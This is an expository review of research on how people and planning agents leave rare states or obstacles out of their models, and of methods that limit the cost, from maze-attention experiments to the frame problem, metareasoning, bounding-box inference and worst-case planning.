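Suppose that the best route takes 12 steps and that one obstacle blocks a tempting shortcut. Each step and each obstacle kept in mind lowers the value by 1, so keeping only that obstacle gives a value of −12 − 1 = −13. Keeping a second one, in a corner that no sensible route goes near, lowers the value to −14. If the person leaves out the obstacle in the shortcut, the plan leads them into it repeatedly and they never reach the goal. A person should therefore keep an obstacle if leaving it out would add more than one step. This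 rule is an impact threshold, and Ho and colleagues describe their penalty for keeping obstacles in mind as a generalisation of the one in Gabaix's model of attention.

In the first experiment, 161 people steered a circle through twelve mazes with the arrow keys. Each maze had the same central walls and seven other obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle and gave higher ratings to the obstacles the model kept. Further experiments separated planning from moving and used other measures.

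| Experiment | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles visible throughout | 161 | Rated awareness |
| Obstacles vanish after the first step | 162 | Rated awareness |
| Some important obstacles lie far from the best route | 156 | Rated awareness for half the people, memory of positions for the other half |
| Obstacles appear only under the mouse pointer | 167 and 179, with different mazes | Which obstacles people uncovered, and for how long |

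The model's predictions matched people's responses on every measure, though not perfectly. But people might remember an obstacle just because they had looked at it or moved past it. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 88 new people look at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. Another 80 followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. These two groups' memories didn't fully account for what the planners remembered, and the model explained part of the difference.

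Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other explanations. In the first two experiments, an obstacle's distance from the route predicted better than the model did. In the remaining experiments, the model predicted better than all the other explanations.

These results don't explain how people find a good set of obstacles to consider. To calculate the predictions, Ho and colleagues made a plan for every possible set (128 plans for seven obstacles) and tested each plan in the real maze. Doing this would take a person much more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues didn't intend the procedure to describe human thought, and they left open how people find a good set.

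### Adding obstacles only when they get in the way

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people don't choose the obstacles in advance. In their model, a person looking at a maze does the following:

1. They imagine a route to the goal, taking only the central walls into account.
2. They follow this route in their head, checking each next square against the maze in front of them.
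3. If they see an obstacle there, they add it to their mental model and plan a new route from that point.
4. They continue to the goal, gradually forgetting obstacles that have not mattered for some time.

This is replanning, but the person runs into the obstacles in imagination, where a dead end does no damage.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on the earlier maze data. For the older model, they used the best-fitting version, in which people revise the set of obstacles as they plan. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's behaviour, where 1 is perfect.

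| Behaviour | Just-in-time model | Model of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering positions, mazes with distant obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering obstacles, first set of mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering obstacles, mazes with distant obstacles | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The models predict almost the same results on the memory test, so Chen and colleagues designed a task in which the predictions differ. They asked 50 people which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were directly in the ball's way but did not affect which bucket it landed in. Others would change where it landed, but the ball had only about an even chance of touching them. If people keep in mind what affects the result, they should remember the second kind better.

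In this task, people better remembered what they were likely to meet, even when it had no effect on the outcome. The envelope planner also keeps what it is likely to meet. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84. The older model's correlated at −0.65, so it tended to predict the opposite of what happened.

In the experiment, even the less likely obstacles had about an even chance of mattering. If people treat rarer events the same way, they will usually leave out an obstacle that the ball touches once in 1,000 falls, just as a plain particle filter misses rare faults.

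The method is efficient for ordinary obstacles. In simulations on 40 random mazes, the just-in-time planner kept fewer obstacles on average than the older model because it ignored those on routes it never tried. It usually gave the best balance between a short route, little computation and little memory. Keeping every obstacle was better only when saving memory mattered little and saving computation mattered a lot, since the planner has to search again whenever it meets an unexpected obstacle. The older model did best when saving computation didn't matter at all and saving memory mattered little.

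Both tasks suit this method unusually well because the scene stays still, everything is in view, and obstacles affect only what comes close to them. A person can therefore leave out an obstacle and find it again with a glance. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to rely more on what they already know, such as the landmarks in their home town.

People may also have habits of attention that don't suit the task. A driver who wants to overtake, for example, needs to represent the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but not one parked at the roadside. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attentional biases to the model of Ho and colleagues, gives a method for inferring them from behaviour, and tests it partly in a driving simulator.

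### Rewards that lie behind a loss

A person can represent a problem correctly and still not think through every sequence of actions. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied where people stop thinking ahead. Forty-six people moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. People first learned the connections, then planned sequences of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 sequences.

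Most moves won or lost 20 pence, while a few won 140 pence or caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In the 140-pence group, people could always avoid the large loss and still earn the maximum. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes included the large loss because a bigger reward followed it.

Huys and colleagues assumed that, after each imagined move, a person stops thinking ahead with probability s and counts whatever follows as zero. On average, the value of a move is then

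money from the move + (1 − s) × value of the best continuation

They estimated one value of s for large losses and another for all other moves. Suppose, for illustration, that a move loses 70 and the next one wins 140, for a total of 70. If s is 0.6 after a large loss, the person gives the later win a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and values the sequence at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14. The person would therefore prefer a sequence that wins 20, and would end up with 50 less.

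For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. Huys and colleagues call this *pruning*, because it removes a whole branch from the tree of possible futures. People pruned no less in the groups where it cost them money, and the 70 group lost the most income by it. People gave a loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain, but this ordinary dislike of losses did not explain the result, because they still seemed to prune after Huys and colleagues allowed for it.

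This kind of omission makes a plan look worse than it is, whereas the missing dead ends in the replanning competitions made plans look better. People left out the reward because it came after a loss. A probability cutoff or an impact threshold would not have excluded it, because it was both certain and large.

People made another mistake when they had only one move left. Moving to one box lost 20 but usually led on to the large reward, which they now had no moves left to collect. The alternative won 20. People still chose the losing move about 40 per cent of the time. They seem to have relied on a stored impression that the box was a good place to be, as it normally was.

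People did not always prune. In short sequences, people in the 70 group often accepted a large loss at the start to get the reward behind it, but they tended to avoid the same loss when it came later in a longer sequence. The study also had only 15 or 16 people in each group and analysed 24 sequences per person, so people may have adapted slightly to how much they lost by pruning without the data showing it. The researchers also had to infer where people stopped looking ahead. They used a model that correctly predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 77 per cent for a model in which people always look ahead to the end.

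### Rare outcomes learned from experience

When results are uncertain, a person's choice depends partly on how they learned the probabilities. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between decisions from description and decisions from experience. Someone who reads the leaflet in a box of medicine has a description of the risks, while someone deciding whether to cross a busy street or back up a hard drive usually has only their own experience. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them, but Hertwig and colleagues found that people gave them too little weight when choosing from experience.

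Researchers usually study such choices with two buttons on a screen, each paying out at random with its own hidden probabilities. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes some experiments in which people try both buttons freely before making a single choice that counts, and others in which every press counts.

People who learn from experience underweight rare events partly because they see small samples. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1, someone who samples seven times has a 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, chance of never seeing it. The outcome may then be missing from their model rather than misjudged. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that this sampling error accounts for the difference between decisions from description and decisions from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight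 rare events more than sampling error can explain.

An experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) supports them. The analysis covered 241 people, who repeatedly chose between a safe door and a risky one and saw after every choice what both doors would have paid. One group faced the gambles in the first two rows below, and the other group faced those in the last two. The final column covers the second half of the experiment.

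| Risky door | Safe door | Choice that ignores the rare outcome | How often people made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +40, 10% of 0 | +36 | risky | 91.3% |
| 90% chance of −40, 10% of 0 | −36 | safe | 93.3% |
| 90% chance of 0, 10% of +40 | +4 | safe | 75.6% |
| 90% chance of 0, 10% of −40 | −4 | risky | 79.1% |

By the second half, each person had made 144 such choices and should have seen about 14 rare outcomes, so they almost certainly knew these outcomes existed. They may have recalled only a few past results each time they chose. A random sample of three memories has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of containing no rare outcome. Mason and colleagues found that a model with three memories best fit their data, although other processes could produce similar choices.

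### Extreme outcomes come to mind more easily

In *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) also assume a mind that can consider only a few outcomes, but they ask which ones it *should* consider. They conclude that it should imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen.

People who imagine a few outcomes at random will badly misjudge a rare, large loss. If an icy pavement carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 1. A person who imagines ten trips at random will imagine no loss 99.9 per cent of the time, and so estimate the expected loss as zero. The rest of the time, they will estimate it as at least 1,000.

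Suppose instead that the person imagines ice on half of the trips, and corrects for this by giving each imagined loss a weight, which is the true probability of ice divided by the probability of imagining it. The weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so each icy trip contributes a loss of 2. The average over ten trips falls between 0.4 and 1.6 about 98 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, and the risk-sensitive particle filter applies a similar idea to robots.

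The estimate of the loss is now reasonable, but ice appears in half of the trips the person imagines. If they judged the frequency of ice by how easily it came to mind, they would greatly overestimate it. Lieder and colleagues use their model to explain why people overestimate the frequency of extreme events, as well as several biases in memory and choice.

The slides for a talk by Lieder and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas. This fits the theory, but the answers don't show how likely people thought another attack was, and some may have had other reasons to stay at home.

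Gambles with two equally likely outcomes provide a clearer test, because neither outcome is rare. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) reports two experiments in which people learned about such gambles from experience. They took more risks for gains than for losses, whereas people who read descriptions of the gambles usually do the opposite. This is what one would expect if the best and worst outcomes come to mind most easily, since remembering a big win makes a gamble more attractive and remembering a big loss makes it less so.

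In the last two rows of Mason and colleagues' table, the rare outcome was also the best or worst in the experiment. People still tended to ignore it, but 12 to 18 percentage points less often than in the comparable rows above.

People can recall an extreme outcome more often than it occurs and still leave it out when they plan. Suppose a large loss occurs 10 per cent of the time, but each memory a person recalls has a 15 per cent chance of being of that loss. If the person recalls three memories, the loss will be missing from all of them 0.85³, or 61 per cent, of the time. The chance per memory would have to be about 21 per cent for the loss to appear in more than half of such samples.

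The pattern therefore depends on whether people are shown the rare outcome or have to remember it when they choose. A description lists it beside the common outcome, while people choosing from experience have to recall it from memories in which common outcomes outnumber it. News reports may work more like descriptions, since they present the attack or the crash without the millions of journeys on which nothing happened.

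### When leaving something out is costly

People's choices can show that they ignored something even when ignoring it did them no harm. In the experiment by Mason and colleagues, the two doors in each pair gave the same number of points on average, so ignoring the rare outcome did not lower anyone's expected score. The maze experiments show that people attend selectively, but their main results concern attention and memory, not how many extra steps people took because of what they ignored. Huys and colleagues measured the loss directly and found that people kept pruning even when it reduced their income.

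If the doors change slightly, neglecting a rare outcome could increase a person's losses. Suppose the safe door loses 4 points, while the risky door has a 10 per cent chance of losing 60, for an average loss of 6. A person who relies on three random memories picks the risky door 73 per cent of the time, so their average regret is 0.73 × 2, or about 1.5 points per choice.

If the rare loss is 600, the risky door loses 60 on average. A person who samples memories at random still picks it 73 per cent of the time, because the size of the loss doesn't affect how often they recall it. Their average regret rises to about 41 points. If the loss were more memorable, and its chance of being recalled in each sample rose from 10 to 15 per cent, their average regret would fall only to about 34 points.

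## How can an agent guard against what it has left out?

Checking every state before dropping it would take too much computation, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to limit these losses. An agent can restore detail near known dangers, or rely less on its model where the predictions are uncertain. It can also reserve some probability for the unknown, prepare for the worst, or move to a situation where the missing information doesn't matter. All of these methods require some knowledge of what the agent has dropped, and none can catch every omission.

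### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett (1984) imagines three robots that have to rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along with the battery.

The designers build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to work out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Its successor, R2D1, labels each side effect as relevant or irrelevant and keeps a list of the irrelevant ones to ignore. It is still adding thousands of side effects to that list when the bomb explodes.

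All three robots have the *frame problem*. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its particular context. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the name for the narrower difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. A planner based on logic needs a rule stating that a blue object stays blue when someone moves it, another for when someone picks it up, and so on for every property and every action. Designers tried to avoid these rules by having the planner assume that nothing changes unless the description of the action mentions it. R1 fails because it makes this assumption and its description of pulling the wagon doesn't mention the bomb.

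More accurate probabilities wouldn't help an agent find the facts that matter. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It assigns 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon and 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time runs out. A probability cutoff can't help, since both facts are almost certain. An impact threshold would pick out the bomb, but only after the robot had worked out how much each fact mattered.

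A designer can give a robot stereotypes of common situations, which direct its attention to the features that usually matter. Dennett accepts that this works while the world fits the stereotypes, but such systems typically can't recover gracefully when it doesn't. He suspects that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by checking their progress often and remembering relevant stories, though the right story still has to come to mind at the right time.

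### Is more thought worth its cost?

R2D1 would have done better to stop thinking and act. *Metareasoning* means reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out an influential version in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In their version, the agent values a computation by how much it expects the result to improve its choice of action, and performs it only if the improvement is worth more than the time it takes. Thinking about the colour of the walls has no value to R2D1, because no answer would change what it does.

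Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat thinking as a decision problem of its own. If each computation costs c, a way of thinking is worth

E(value of the action chosen) − c × E(number of computations)

The best way of thinking provably uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the amount by which each computation reduces the agent's utility. For example, if complete knowledge would improve a robot's choice by 5 units on average and each computation reduces its utility by 0.1, the robot should perform at most 50 computations on average.

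Finding the best way of thinking is usually too hard, so many programs use a *myopic* rule, which considers one computation at a time and assumes that no more will follow. An illustrative case shows how this can fail. An agent has one option that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another whose success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the second option at a cost of 0.001 each time, and estimates its success rate as

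(successes + 1) / (simulations + 2)

One success would raise the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. No single simulation can change the agent's choice, so an agent following the myopic rule runs none. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to 3/4. An agent that simulates once, and again only if the first simulation succeeds, gains an average of 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017, before subtracting an average of 0.0015 for the simulations.

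Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy calls for more thought whenever the myopic rule does, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call its assumption untenable in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello used it to choose which positions to examine, and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

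Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. The agent could ask whether that estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, calls this Hamlet's problem. He calls a related difficulty the problem of turning stones, in which the agent has to judge which considerations are relevant without first examining them.

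Loui avoids the regress by giving up the demand for an optimal decision. His agent treats each small model as an argument for an action, which can be defeated by an argument from a model that includes more considerations. In his example, an academic is choosing between renting an Alfa Romeo and an economy car. The department will pay for the Alfa with a probability of 0.4. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the academic values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so the Alfa is the better choice. Including the department chairman's annoyance lowers the Alfa's two values to 8 and −4, for an average of 0.8, and the economy car becomes the better choice. The academic acts on the best argument available when time runs out, and may have missed something important.

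Designers can do some of the work in advance by comparing search strategies. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging an agent by whether its program is the best its machine could run in its environment. The agent doesn't have to justify each computation as it acts, but someone has to find a good program for it. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies use greedy or approximate methods to decide what to compute, or keep to small problems.

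Metareasoning has a further weakness when the model is truncated, because the agent uses that model to estimate what a computation might reveal. If the model gives a state zero probability, investigating that state seems to have no value, so the agent has no reason to look for its mistake.

### Why zero is hard to undo

Experience can't correct this mistake through ordinary Bayesian updating. After a slide, the pavement robot should revise its probability of ice by the rule

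P(ice | slide) = P(slide | ice) × P(ice) / P(slide)

If P(ice) is zero, the result is zero, however well ice would explain the slide. Suppose the robot slides on 90 per cent of its trips when there is ice and on 10 per cent when there isn't. Each slide multiplies the odds of ice by nine. A robot that starts with a probability of 1 in a million will put the chance of ice at about 83 per cent after seven straight slides. A robot that starts with a probability of zero will still put it at zero after 700 slides.

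The robot gets a clearer warning if it observes something that its model rules out completely. P(slide) is then zero, and the robot can't update its beliefs because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. This failure shows that the model is missing something. A truncated model misleads the agent for longer when the states it keeps give every observation some probability, however small.

Giving an omitted state a tiny positive probability would prevent the lock-in. But to do that, the agent has to represent the state, either separately or as part of a catch-all state.

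### Restoring detail near danger

The portfolio that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose, to keep their robot from replanning in traffic, uses a detailed model only where danger is close. The planner builds its truncated model as follows:

1. A person lists features that identify risky states, in which the agent shouldn't stop to replan.
2. The planner takes random walks of limited length through the full problem, uses them to create small sample problems, and solves these.
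3. From the samples, it estimates how likely the agent is to reach a risky state from each state.
4. Where that probability is at least 0.25, it keeps every outcome of each action. Everywhere else it keeps only the most likely outcome.

An agent has to add the extra detail to its model before it reaches the danger. For example, once a robot is in the street, improving its model of the street can't undo the decision that led it there.

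Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method with 30 samples and averaged the results over 100 trials. In one domain, an electric car had to decide when to buy electricity and when to sell it back, without knowing exactly when its owner would leave. The researchers used charging records from an American university campus, with four reward functions. In the other two domains, a car drove around a racetrack and a boat sailed in changing winds, with six problems in each. They compared the portfolio with two models, one that keeps a single outcome per action and one that keeps two.

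The table gives results for five of the 16 problems. The middle three columns show how often, on average, the agent entered a risky state for which it had no planned action. The extra cost is relative to the best possible policy.

| Problem | One outcome | Two outcomes | Portfolio | Extra cost with portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, fourth reward function | 19.90 | 12.09 | 0 | 11.1% |
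| Racetrack, Square-3 | 20.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 | 17.2% |
| Sailing, size 40, goal in corner | 13.51 | 15.98 | 9.88 | 2.9% |
| Sailing, size 80, goal in middle | 52.9 | 11.61 | 0 | 5.0% |

The portfolio had the fewest risky encounters, or tied for the fewest, in 14 of the 16 problems. The two-outcome model had fewer in Square-3 and Ring-5. The portfolio's cost was never more than 17.2 per cent above the optimum, while the one-outcome model's was up to 88 per cent above it. Planning with the portfolio took 21 to 46 per cent less time than solving the full model in car charging, and more than 70 per cent less in the other two domains.

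These gains depend on the list of risky features. On the racetrack, the list included walls, potholes and moving away from the goal. If nobody had thought of potholes, they would not have caused the planner to add detail nearby. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that an agent might learn to recognise risky states from samples or human demonstrations, but they leave this for future work.

The method can also miss a danger that is on the list. The threshold of 0.25 is a probability cutoff, and the pavement robot's chance of sliding on a fast trip is only 0.1. If sliding were the robot's only way of reaching the street, the planner would leave out the slide, however harmful it was. Sampling can also leave out unlikely states. If one random walk in 100 reaches a certain risky state, a set of 30 walks will miss it 74 per cent of the time.

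### Trusting the model less where its errors matter

An agent that learns its model from experience may not have enough memory to represent the world accurately, however much data it collects. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) let such an agent rely on its model only where errors would make little difference to its value estimates.

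The main test takes place in a hallway. The agent must move ten steps right to reach a prize, and each step lowers its total reward by 1. It wins only if it arrives just as a status light reaches full intensity. The light's next setting depends on its current and previous settings, but the agent's model uses only the current one, so the agent can't predict the light reliably. Two more lights come on when the agent wins.

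One version of the model predicts the average of what might happen. When the agent arrives, this model predicts that each prize light will be at a third of full intensity, which never happens. The agent treats a light that dim as off, so it never wins in its model and never learns to go right. An agent that learned from experience without any model did better and learned to win the prize.

The remedy is to combine several estimates of an action's value. One uses only real experience, while the others use the model to look two or more steps ahead. If an estimate has uncertainty u, its weight is proportional to

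exp(−u / τ)

where τ controls how strongly uncertainty counts against an estimate. With τ = 1, for example, an estimate with an uncertainty of 2 has about 14 per cent of the weight of one with no uncertainty.

u is hard to measure. The agent could simulate the future many times and see how much the results vary. Talvitie and colleagues show how this can fail by giving the hallway ten prize lights instead of two. The task doesn't change, but a model that predicts each light separately now gives the prize a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Forty simulated arrivals will almost certainly all miss the prize, and because their results agree, the agent trusts the model where its error is largest.

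*Bounding-box inference* tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. At each simulated step, the model takes these ranges and returns the ranges that could follow. The agent considers every action that might be best somewhere within them, and u is the gap between the highest and lowest value it could end up with. Even an improbable outcome counts in full, so adding more lights makes no difference.

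When the agent learned its model as decision trees, the bounding-box method beat learning without a model even with ten lights, while the simulation methods failed badly. With neural networks, the bounding-box method's advantage over learning without a model was smaller. In a harder task, swinging up a jointed robot arm, it did about as well as learning without a model. It helped more when the researchers added an irrelevant variable that changed at random.

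The method tends to overestimate uncertainty because it assumes all the variables could reach their extremes together, so the agent uses its model less than it could. Talvitie and colleagues accept this because ignoring a good prediction usually does less harm than trusting a bad one.

The ranges can still leave out a rare disaster, because the agent learns them from data. In the decision trees, they run from the smallest outcome observed so far to the largest. If a robot has never slid, its ranges don't include a slide, and that omission can make its model seem precise. The neural networks estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles, which reintroduces a probability cutoff into a method designed to ignore probabilities. Their ranges can therefore exclude an extreme outcome even after the agent has seen it.

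### Leaving room for the unknown

An agent can also allow for possibilities that it can't yet describe. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), Halpern, Rong and Saxena study an agent that may not know all the actions available to it. They give it a special action, exploring, which may reveal a new one. Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on how its chance of discovering a new action changes as it keeps exploring without finding one.

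Suppose that one useful action remains undiscovered, and that after earlier failures the attempt numbered t finds it with a probability of 1/(t + 1). The chance that the first T attempts all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

An agent that keeps exploring may or may not find an action it has left out, depending on how quickly its chance of success falls. If attempt t, counting from 1, succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1) when all earlier attempts have failed, the chance that the agent still hasn't found the action approaches zero, so it will eventually find it. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance of never finding it is 1/2, even with unlimited time. Leaving aside attempts that are certain to succeed, the agent is sure to find the action only if the probabilities add up to infinity. The agent can't tell from a long run of failures which case it is in, so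 it needs some prior knowledge of how discoveries happen.

Exploring is more useful for finding missed opportunities than for avoiding hazards. The pavement robot might find a better way to travel by exploring, but it might not discover a stairwell until it falls in.

Once the agent becomes aware of a new state, it has to fit that state into its beliefs. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called *reverse Bayesianism*. The agent makes room for the new state by reducing the probabilities of all the old ones in the same proportion, so their ratios don't change. For example, when the pavement robot discovers slides and gives them a probability of 0.1, its probabilities of arriving on time and late fall from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.6 and 0.3, the values they had before slides were left out.

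The rule doesn't determine the new state's probability, which has to come from evidence or a guess. Keeping the old ratio may also be wrong. If the robot slid because of ice, and ice also slows it on trips when it doesn't slide, the robot should now consider late arrivals more likely relative to punctual ones.

In later work, Karni and Vierø let the agent expect discoveries by giving some probability to consequences that it can't describe. This resembles the catch-all state. The agent could estimate that probability from how often it has met something new. For example, a robot that has been surprised on 3 of its last 1,000 trips might give a probability of about 0.003 to a surprise on the next one. But the robot can't tell from this record how bad the next surprise will be. If the first three were a puddle, a dog and a closed gate, it has little basis for estimating the harm from a collapsed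 bridge.

### Assuming the worst

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution over all possible observations. The agent therefore doesn't have to assign a probability to every unknown. It judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set.

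This makes it easier for a small agent to hold a true hypothesis. For example, every second digit of a sequence might be 0, while the others follow a rule too complex for the agent to store. The agent can't store a correct hypothesis about the whole sequence, but it can store the set of all sequences in which every second digit is 0, which includes the true one. It can then predict half of the digits and make no assumption about the rest. The theory thus replaces realizability with the weaker requirement that at least one of the agent's partial descriptions be true.

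If that requirement holds and the agent can learn without making a fatal mistake, its average result will eventually be about as good as the best result that the true partial description guarantees. The result may be better, because the worst case that the description allows may not happen.

This protection can leave the pavement robot worse off on average, as another example with invented numbers shows. Say the fast trip has a loss of 10, the slow trip has a loss of 15, and a slide adds 30 to either. The robot knows only that the probability of a slide is between 0 and 0.3 on the fast trip and between 0.02 and 0.05 on the slow one. In the worst case, the expected loss is 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19 for the fast trip and 15 + 0.05 × 30 = 16.5 for the slow one. The robot therefore goes slowly, and its expected loss can't exceed 16.5 if the ranges are right. If the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.02,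 the expected loss is 13 for the fast trip and 15.6 for the slow one, so the robot's caution gives it a regret of 2.6.

Wider ranges make the guarantee more likely to hold but less useful. If the robot allows for the pavement collapsing whichever trip it makes, both trips may have the same worst case, and then the rule won't help it choose. If it leaves out collapses and one happens, the guarantee doesn't apply. So someone must decide which disasters to include, which is the problem of relevance again. Much of the theory also concerns idealised agents, and finding the worst case in a large set can take more computation than averaging over a single distribution.

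### Making the difference stop mattering

Sometimes an agent can act so that the missing information no longer affects what it should do. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with a rescue robot 200 metres underground. Its sensors have detected either a methane leak or smoke from a fire, and its battery is at 14 per cent. Analysing the gas would use about 6 per cent, and so would forcing open the ventilation doors. If it does both, it won't reach the surface.

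Analysing the gas would *distinguish* the two possibilities. In Guo and Wang's example, opening the doors clears the shaft in either case, so the robot can leave by the same route without knowing what went wrong. They call this *homogenizing*. The pavement robot could do something similar by moving to the side farthest from the street. If it would stay on the pavement even after a slide there, whether the ground is wet matters much less.

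Guo and Wang prove how much evidence this can save. Let δ be the acceptable probability of failure, and g the probability that the agent ends up where the same recovery plan works for both faults. The agent has to collect evidence of at least

kl(1 − δ − g, δ)

where kl(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Once g reaches 1 − 2δ, the required evidence is zero. As an illustration, suppose δ is 0.1 and each test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, which provides about 0.83 units of evidence.

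| Chance of reaching a state with a shared plan (g) | Minimum evidence | Minimum average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

These are lower limits, and the agent may need more evidence than this.

Guo and Wang tested a planner based on the idea in two simulations, one in which an agent had to repair a network of computer services and one in which a robot with hidden damage had to cross a grid. The planner looks for plans whose estimated chance of failure is at most 10 per cent under every fault that is still plausible. Among these, it picks the one with the best chance of success under the worst fault.

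Guo and Wang scored each planner by its success under the worst fault, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their planner beat the best competing method that stayed within the failure limit by 0.007 to 0.351. Some other methods succeeded more often but broke the limit, including one that scored 0.91 in the grid world with a failure rate of 32 per cent.

To find out why their planner did well, Guo and Wang removed the actions that could make one recovery plan work for several faults. Its score fell by 0.12 to 0.34. They then added substitute actions that had the same cost but not this effect, and the score stayed just as low. This is good evidence that the planner gained from changing the situation rather than from having more actions to choose from. But Guo and Wang built both environments to isolate this effect, so the tests don't measure how often actions with this effect are available in real problems.

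An action that homogenizes can protect an agent from causes it hasn't thought of. In the network example, switching to a standby database works whichever service has crashed, and it might also work for a crash that isn't on the agent's list. The method doesn't guarantee this, because it requires a finite list of possible faults, a fixed set of recovery plans and good estimates of how each plan performs under each fault. The mine robot also has to be right about the effect of opening the doors. Fresh air can feed a fire, and a robot whose model leaves that out may make the fire worse while believing the shaft is safe.
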